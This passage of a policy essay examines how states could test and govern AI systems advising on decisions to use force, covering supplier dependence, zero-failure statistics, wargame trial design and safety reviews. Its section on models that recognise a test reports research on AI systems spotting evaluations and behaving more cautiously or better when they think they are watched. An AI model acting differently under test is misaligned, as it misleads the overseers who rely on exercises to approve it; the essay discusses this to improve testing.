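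Such a broad committee could hardly meet, examine a warning and agree within four hours. It would do most of its work before a crisis, when it could set the triggers and approve the fallback. During a crisis, a single member on duty who knew the system's limits would be more useful.

Osoba thinks a governance programme for responsible AI could encourage accountability even if it specifies few details. He also describes a hypothetical case in which slow procedures delay a state's decision and so weaken its ability to deter an attack. For the border state, a minimal standard might require officials to name a person responsible for each model and list the conditions in which nobody has tested it. Officials would do this in advance, so it would take almost no time in the crisis, and an analyst could see from the list that nobody has tested the model during a harvest. But officials could easily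 satisfy such a short standard on paper without following it in practice.

Audit trails are most useful after a crisis, but they can also help during one if analysts can read them at the time. On the third night, a log would show that the flags stopped minutes after the update. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability. Even a perfect log can show that the rail data raised the warning to 85% but not who should have questioned it. Deeks recommends openness about reviews of AI errors, with investigations of civilian casualties as a possible model. Publishing the findings would help other states hold a government to account, but a government that has started a needless war has strong reasons to keep them secret.

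### Dependence on private suppliers

The third night began with a supplier's decision, and a state may have little control over such decisions. In Erskine's collection, Miah Hammond-Errey of Deakin University examines what AI needs besides the model: data, connections, energy, computing capacity and skilled workers. She argues that a few companies' power over this infrastructure can affect how a state decides on war. She recommends that governments map their dependencies, forecast new ones and build public capabilities where necessary. Such a map would also show where a backup model could fail along with the main system because both run on the same company's cloud.

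Suppliers can change their terms as well as their software. Erskine and Miller recount that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 but kept its ban on developing weapons, and that Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Both changes gave armed forces more access, but they also show that a company can, on its own, revise a policy that a defence ministry relies on.

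In 2026 a dispute threatened the US military's access to an AI model. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with up to six months for the department to phase them out. The attack on Iran began the next day, and Central Command reportedly used Claude in it. The government had rejected the supplier but could not immediately replace its product. This case concerns how forces fight, but a state would have the same difficulty replacing a model built into its threat assessments.

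Allied states have even less control. Law Gazette's *Buy, buy, buy! Adopt, adopt, adopt! Use, use, use!*, a commentary for lawyers, reports that Anthropic disabled access to some advanced systems for all customers during another dispute with the US government. It warns that government orders could cut foreign nationals off from a range of AI tools. An ally could therefore lose a system during a crisis because of a dispute it had no part in.

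The state could run the model itself. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that a country should decide when its systems receive updates and should block the supplier's remote access to them. Companies that sell privately hosted models would profit from this advice, but following it would have prevented the fault on the third night. The state would then need its own staff to repair and update the model.

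Full independence is expensive. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) questions whether Britain's £2 billion of investment will bring sovereignty over AI or only "managed dependence". Managed dependence may be enough for a fallback. A ministry doesn't have to build a leading model, but it should hold a copy of a version it has tested and have a contractual right to keep running it during a dispute. It also needs analysts who can finish the morning brief if that copy fails.

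## How can the process be tested when real cases are so rare?

A ministry with tested software and a prepared fallback still doesn't know how its officials would handle a false warning reported with high confidence. War scares are too rare to provide enough evidence, so the ministry has to rely on exercises. These can expose a weak safeguard or show which of two safeguards works better, but they can't show that a disastrous error is extremely unlikely.

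### What a clean record proves

Suppose officials face a false warning in each of 60 exercises and reject it every time. If their true rate of accepting such warnings were 5%, the chance of rejecting all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5%. This record is hard to reconcile with a failure rate above 5%, but a 3% rate would still produce it about 16% of the time.

More generally, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate *p* is the value for which

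(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the calculation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it because some were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. A ministry that wants an upper limit of one in a thousand on the failure rate needs about 3,000 exercises without a failure, which would take 58 years at one a week.

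*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism in such limits compounds when people combine them, which can exaggerate the risk. Suppose a false warning has to get past a sensor check, an analyst and a red team to reach the cabinet, and the ministry has tested each of them 60 times without a failure. Assuming a 5% failure rate for each would be far too pessimistic, because all three are unlikely to be at their upper limits at once. Testing the whole chain 60 times avoids this problem and also reveals faults that arise between the steps.

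The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Sixty versions of the grain-train story, played by the same ten officials, provide much less evidence than sixty independent trials would.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Engineers have long faced this problem with aircraft software, which may need to have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that a single copy of such software would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

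They found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This calculation assumes that the tester can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one. A government decides on war much less often than once a month, but an exercise with officials takes hours, and experts may still disagree afterwards about whether force was justified.

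A ministry could run the software alone through millions of simulated crises. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They point out that the main doubt then concerns the test harness, which feeds cases to the software, and the oracle, the method of deciding whether each answer is right. A million runs will not reveal the grain-train error if the simulation never includes a harvest in the neighbouring country.

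A long record of real use is also weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagine an observer who starts out knowing nothing about how reliable a system is. After a time *t*₀ without a failure, the probability of going another time *t* without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 20 good years, the chance of another 20 is therefore only 50%, and the chance of another 80 is 20%. An observer with good reasons to trust the system could be more confident, but those reasons need evidence too. A supplier's reputation provides little of that evidence. If all ten of its earlier products met their requirements, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of doing so.

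Twenty years without a failure may be weak evidence that a warning process is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish failures per hour from failures per demand. The second measure suits a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. By that measure, a decision process that has faced one war scare in 20 years has been tested only once.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, correcting some readers who had taken their 1993 paper to set a fixed numerical limit. They recommend stating a claim together with the confidence it deserves. The ministry could tell the cabinet, for example, "We are 95% confident that our officials accept fewer than 5% of false warnings of the kinds we tried." The words "of the kinds we tried" matter because the next false warning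 may be of another kind.

### Testing the software in changed conditions

The cheapest test runs the software alone on data from unusual conditions. A single average can hide a failure in those conditions. Suppose 95% of the test images come from ordinary weeks, when the detection models are right 99% of the time, and 5% come from harvest weeks, when they are right 60% of the time. Their overall accuracy is still 97%. Probasco and colleagues recommend testing under different operating conditions and telling users where a system performs well and where it performs badly.

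They also want developers to limit any language model to a defined set of tasks. Some early products were advertised as all-purpose assistants that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate plans and send commands to an unmanned vehicle. Nobody can test every combination of these tasks, and users will probably try some that the testers didn't.

The ICRC warns that machine learning can fail in ways that are "impossible to anticipate in testing" and that these failures can cause errors in every later step. Component tests are therefore more useful for ruling a system out than for approving it. They can show that a model misreads harvest traffic, but a model that passes may still have faults the tests didn't reveal.

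### Replaying past crises

Real crises supply details that a scenario writer might not think of, but a language model's training data probably includes accounts of how the famous ones ended. If a ministry tests a model on the NORAD warning data of November 1979, the model may advise waiting because historians wrote that the alarm was false. That correct answer would not show whether the model can assess a new warning.

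Changing the names and dates may not disguise a historical case, since a model could recognise the Cuban Missile Crisis from a blockade and a dispute over missiles on an island. Testers can ask the model which event the case resembles, or ask for a detail they left out. If it answers correctly, they should discard the case. Even if it doesn't, some memory of the event may still influence its answer in the test. Events after the model's training are safer, and so are cases from the ministry's own secret files, as long as the supplier never gains access to them.

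Human players have the same advantage of hindsight. Replays also can't show what would have happened after a different decision. The ministry should therefore judge whether a recommendation fits the evidence available at the time. By that standard, a model that always advises waiting would do well on false alarms and badly on real attacks, so a set of replays should include both.

### Planting errors and withdrawing the system

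A seeded error is a known fault that testers plant to see whether the process catches it. Because the testers know the right answer, they avoid much of the oracle problem. Airport security software already does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags, then telling screeners whether they noticed them. This measures the screeners' performance and gives them practice at spotting weapons, which they rarely see.

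In the border case, testers could plant the error at different points. They could count each train twice in the sensor data, leave "single source of unknown reliability" out of a summary, or put 85% in the threat analysis when the evidence supports 60%. If analysts catch the double count but miss the omission from the summary, the ministry knows which step to repair.

A planted error must never reach the live warning system, as a test scenario did at NORAD in November 1979. NORAD later built a test facility away from its command centre. A ministry would need separate computers, clear markings on every exercise document and a code word to stop the exercise. It should also keep real forces out of the exercise, because a neighbouring state that sees aircraft disperse won't know that the threat is imaginary.

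Testers can check the fallback by withdrawing the system halfway through an exercise. For example, they might switch off the outlier models at six in the morning and see whether the cabinet still gets an honest brief at nine. They should sometimes withdraw the system without an announcement, or degrade it slowly, because an official who is told that the software is off doesn't have to notice the failure. The exercise can show that analysts lack access to the original images or don't know who may restore the models, but it can't show how they would behave if they feared for their own families.

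### Wargames with a control group

Tests of single faults don't show whether a safeguard improves the final decision. In an ordinary wargame, one group plays a crisis once, so nobody can tell whether the safeguard, the players or luck produced the result. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends studying decision-support AI in nuclear crises through experimental wargames, which combine the realism of a military game with the methods of social science. Testers randomly assign teams to play the same crisis with or without the feature under study.

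Language models can also play both sides of a game, and Payne notes that they can play thousands of games that would be too expensive to run with people. These games show how the software behaves, but they don't test whether a tired minister would believe its output.

### One trial from start to finish

Suppose the ministry wants to test one safeguard, a written case against the recommendation that would go to the cabinet with any proposal for force. It recruits teams of four officials and randomly gives half the teams this safeguard. Every team plays four short crises, each with a different imaginary neighbour. In three, the software correctly warns of an attack. In the other, the neighbour is moving grain, but the software warns of an attack with the same confidence. The crises come in random order, and teams know that the software can be wrong but not how often.

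A team accepts a warning if it recommends force because of it. Suppose the ministry expects 50% of teams to accept the false warning without the safeguard and hopes for 25% with it. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true effect is that large. With *p*₁ = 0.5, *p*₂ = 0.25 and their average *p̄* = 0.375, a standard formula for the number of teams in each arm is

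*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of mistaking chance for an effect, and the 0.84 sets the power. The result is

(1.342 + 0.556)² / 0.0625 ≈ 58.

The trial therefore needs 116 teams, or 464 officials. That number is large but not unreasonable. Lamparth (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, a little under half as many, for a crisis wargame. With only 15 teams in each arm, the ministry would miss an effect this large about 70% of the time. To detect a smaller improvement, from 50% to 40%, it would need almost 390 teams in each arm.

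Adding a test group of officials who work without any software would also be valuable. Deeks, in the collection edited by Erskine, recommends that states hesitate to deploy systems that aren't more accurate than people. A ministry can't apply that standard unless it knows how accurate its officials are without software.

### What to measure

The trial needs at least four measures, because a safeguard can improve one of them and worsen another.

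| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Share of planted errors that teams reject before recommending an action | A team finds that the trains don't stop near the tanks |
| Sound advice rejected | Share of correct recommendations that teams dismiss or act on too late | A team dismisses a warning of a real attack |
| Time to detection | Time from the arrival of the false output until someone identifies the fault | An analyst questions the rail data after 25 minutes |
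| Recovery | Time from detection until the team reaches a justified decision and has corrected every document that repeated the error | The planners also withdraw the strike plan based on the warning |

Average detection times can mislead. Suppose 29 teams without the safeguard find the fault after an average of 20 minutes, while 44 teams with it take 30 minutes. The safeguard seems to slow detection, but it may have helped 15 teams find a fault they would otherwise have missed. A fairer comparison is the share of all teams that find the fault before a deadline.

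Observers should also record why a team rejected a warning. A team that dislikes computers may reject the false warning without noticing anything wrong with it. The sound warnings expose this, as the following made-up results show:

| | No safeguard | Written case against | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warnings accepted | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Sound warnings rejected | 10% | 20% | 100% |
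| Errors caught minus sound warnings rejected | 40 points | 55 points | 0 points |

By the last measure, the written case is an improvement and blanket distrust is useless. But this measure treats both errors as equally costly, and they seldom are. Let *q* be the share of real-world warnings that are false, *a* the share of false warnings that officials accept, and *r* the share of sound ones that they reject. With the earlier costs *F* for needless force and *M* for failing to answer an attack, the expected loss per warning is

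*q* × *a* × *F* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × *M*.

Suppose half of all warnings are false. The safeguard then reduces the large country's loss from 24 to about 14 (*F* = 90, *M* = 30) but raises the small country's loss from 36 to about 38 (*F* = 90, *M* = 270). The same trial would therefore support the safeguard in one country and count slightly against it in the other. The small country also benefits if more than about 55% of warnings are false. Attacks are so rare that this is quite likely, unless officials have already filtered the warnings well.

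The trial is also better at detecting the benefit than the harm. Detecting a rise in rejected sound warnings from 10% to 20% requires about 199 independent judgements in each arm. Each arm has 174, and the three judgements from each team are not fully independent, because a cautious team will tend to be cautious each time. A ministry could easily adopt a harmful safeguard because the rise in rejected sound warnings was "not significant".

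The design has two more limits. Three in four warnings in the exercise are sound, so officials may trust the software more than they would in a job where false alarms are common. The difference between the arms is therefore more informative than either arm's acceptance rate. The trial also covers only false alarms. Another trial should test false reassurance, for example by having the software report a harvest while the neighbouring country loads its tanks, because officials who learn to question alarms may not also question good news.

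### What real exercises have measured

Several organisations have already run exercises with human players and AI, though mostly for other purposes. In the first of three planned US Air Force wargames called DASH, new AI tools made a command staff's decisions seven times faster, according to the air force's own account in Breaking Defense. The commentary *The Machines Are Here* (RealClearWire, 2025) reports that machines in the second game produced recommendations sixteen times faster than people, and that two companies' software generated more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems. The Royal Australian Air Force, in a summary, calls the recommendations "comparably accurate".

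Those games concerned battle management in a war that had already begun. Speed and quantity are also poor measures of resilience. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems works out to 300 per problem, far more than a staff can check. If the software was about as accurate as people, most staff could safely accept most of its advice, but the ministry in the border case needs to know what happens when the advice is wrong.

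The National Security Institute at George Mason University tested something closer to the decision to resort to force in *Artificial Instinct* (2024). Human and AI versions of the US National Security Council responded side by side to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The AI council made recommendations on nearly every aspect of the crisis, including evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication. The human council concentrated on the few large decisions it considered most pressing. The AI's list might remind officials of something they had neglected or take up time they needed for the main question, and one game can't show which effect is stronger.

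NSI has also used AI to play the opponent in a NATO Arctic wargame. Its report, *Playing the Adversary* (2026), concludes that a credible AI adversary needs transparent decision logic and a detailed account of its strategic objectives. It adds that future systems must include leadership dynamics, institutional constraints and strategic culture. Without these, officials might learn to beat the software and gain false confidence about the real opponent.

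Board games offer more data on how people treat strategic advice. *Diplomacy* is a game of alliances and betrayal in which players negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) describes 12 games in which an AI suggested moves and messages to 41 people. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages. Experienced players accepted 6.4% of the moves and 3.4% of the messages.

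The contrast between novices and experienced players matters because most ministers are novices at deciding on war. But accepting the AI's suggestion doesn't by itself show that someone trusted it too much. A novice may be right to follow a good suggestion, while an experienced player may reject it because she already has a better plan. Planting a bad move among the AI's suggestions would help to distinguish too much trust from good judgment.

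It can also be hard to tell which adviser made a mistake. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this in a naval game where two AIs, one for attack and one for defence, advise a human commander on how many aircraft to send to each region. If a loss becomes clear only later, she may blame the wrong adviser. In the border case, officials could withdraw the strategy models when the fault lay in the rail counter, so a measure of recovery should include whether they withdrew the right component.

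Kahn and colleagues want experiments like their West Point study to include non-commissioned officers and mid- to late-career officers. A ministry running such experiments should add the people who would advise on war, including diplomats, lawyers and ministers. If ministers are too busy to take part, their part of the process remains untested.

### What defence testing rules cover

Existing rules require some of this. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires realistic operational testing and retesting after changes. It would apply to armed underwater vehicles that defend a state automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to software that responds to a cyberattack automatically. It also doesn't cover decision-support software that only writes an assessment.

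Probasco and colleagues describe separate US guidance on responsible AI, which includes a toolkit for developers, as lengthy and detailed. They offer commanders three simpler questions: whether a system has a clear scope, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well its human operator understands its output. Britain's main policy on AI in defence, issued in November 2024, calls for testing throughout a system's life. Such rules tend to apply to one product at a time, but the grain-train error depends on how several products, analysts and aides work together.

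Testing also needs staff. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing from 94 people to about 45. He said this would reduce bureaucracy and deliver weapons faster. A smaller office can still do good work, but a trial of 116 teams would compete for staff with everything else it has to examine.

Allies could share the testing. In the collection edited by Erskine, Deeks suggests that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, test how their AI systems interact as partners and as opponents. A bill in the US Congress, the Five AIs Act, proposed something similar. If each of the five ran 60 clean exercises, the combined 300 would lower the upper limit from 5% to 1%. That works only if they test the same software and procedures. If the systems differ, the combined result is a better guide to the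 average ally than to any one of them.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the software behaves in an exercise as it would in a crisis. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one test and one real case at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a human comparison.

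Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they think they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit (Anthropic, 2025). When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour increased in some of their tests. Newer models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, and there is no good reason to assume that they are worse at spotting a test.

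A model that recognizes a test can change its answers to questions about war. In Chupilkin's experiment, a sentence announcing a test made every model less willing to order a war. A model might also become more cautious if it infers from an invented country or a suspiciously tidy file that it is being tested. The ministry would then approve an adviser that recommends force more readily in a real crisis than it did in the test.

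Testers can make an exercise harder for the model to recognise by including real formats, typing errors, irrelevant reports and ordinary peacetime days. They can run the same case with and without signs of a test and compare the answers. They can also send the model copies of routine live material and check whether it behaves as it did in the exercise. None of these methods proves that the model failed to recognise the test, so a good result in an exercise should count for less when the model's logs contain references to a test.

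People recognise exercises too. An official who expects a planted error will look harder for one, which makes the process seem better than it is. The ministry could instead plant one error every few months in routine assessments, with the head of analysis ready to remove it before it goes any further. That would measure attention more accurately, though only for the early steps of the process.

### A safety review that can say no

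Someone has to decide what to do with this incomplete evidence, and Assaad and Williams propose that trained experts do so in a formal safety review before a state uses a decision-support system for decisions on force. The experts can decide against using the system. Otherwise, they specify the measures that would make its use safe enough and the events that would trigger a new assessment. The organisation has to support these later assessments and document the roles of the software and of the people who work with it.

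The power to refuse is the most important part. They did not include it in their earlier proposal in Erskine's collection, where they expected a risk assessment to lead to suitable mitigations. If the only permitted result is "use it, with precautions", an expert who finds no adequate precaution cannot record that conclusion.

Assaad and Williams also think the only realistic test may be the crisis itself, which is in tension with the proposal. A reviewer therefore can't certify that the whole system is safe, but she can still approve narrow uses. In the border case, she might let the detection models determine which images analysts open first, but forbid giving the cabinet a probability from the threat analysis until that analysis has passed a trial on harvest traffic.

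Useful triggers for retesting would include a new model version, a new source of data, a new task and a near miss. After each, the ministry has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies. If a supplier updates its model every month and the ministry starts again with 60 exercises each time, the ministry has to run 720 a year. It could run fewer tests after minor updates, but then it must acknowledge that its 5% limit applied to an older version.

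A crisis should also be a trigger, since it changes the conditions in which the system works, but it is a bad time to convene a review. The experts would have to decide in advance which functions to switch off when a crisis begins, so officials could follow that decision without waiting for a meeting.

Assaad and Williams suggest nuclear regulation as a possible model for the independent regulator that would oversee these reviews. Nuclear regulators can demand evidence before a reactor starts, and some can shut it down. A regulator of software used in decisions about war would need similar powers, along with access to secret data and suppliers' models. Otherwise, the ministry could satisfy the regulator with well-written documents alone.

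Operators who doubt a reactor's protection system can usually shut the reactor down and accept the loss of electricity, but a state facing a possible attack has no equivalent safe option, because holding back can also be a disastrous mistake. Nuclear regulation also doesn't prove extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier reactor, without matching progress in showing that software could meet it. A regulator could have the power to refuse a licence, as in the nuclear industry, but it should not set a numerical target that nobody can test.
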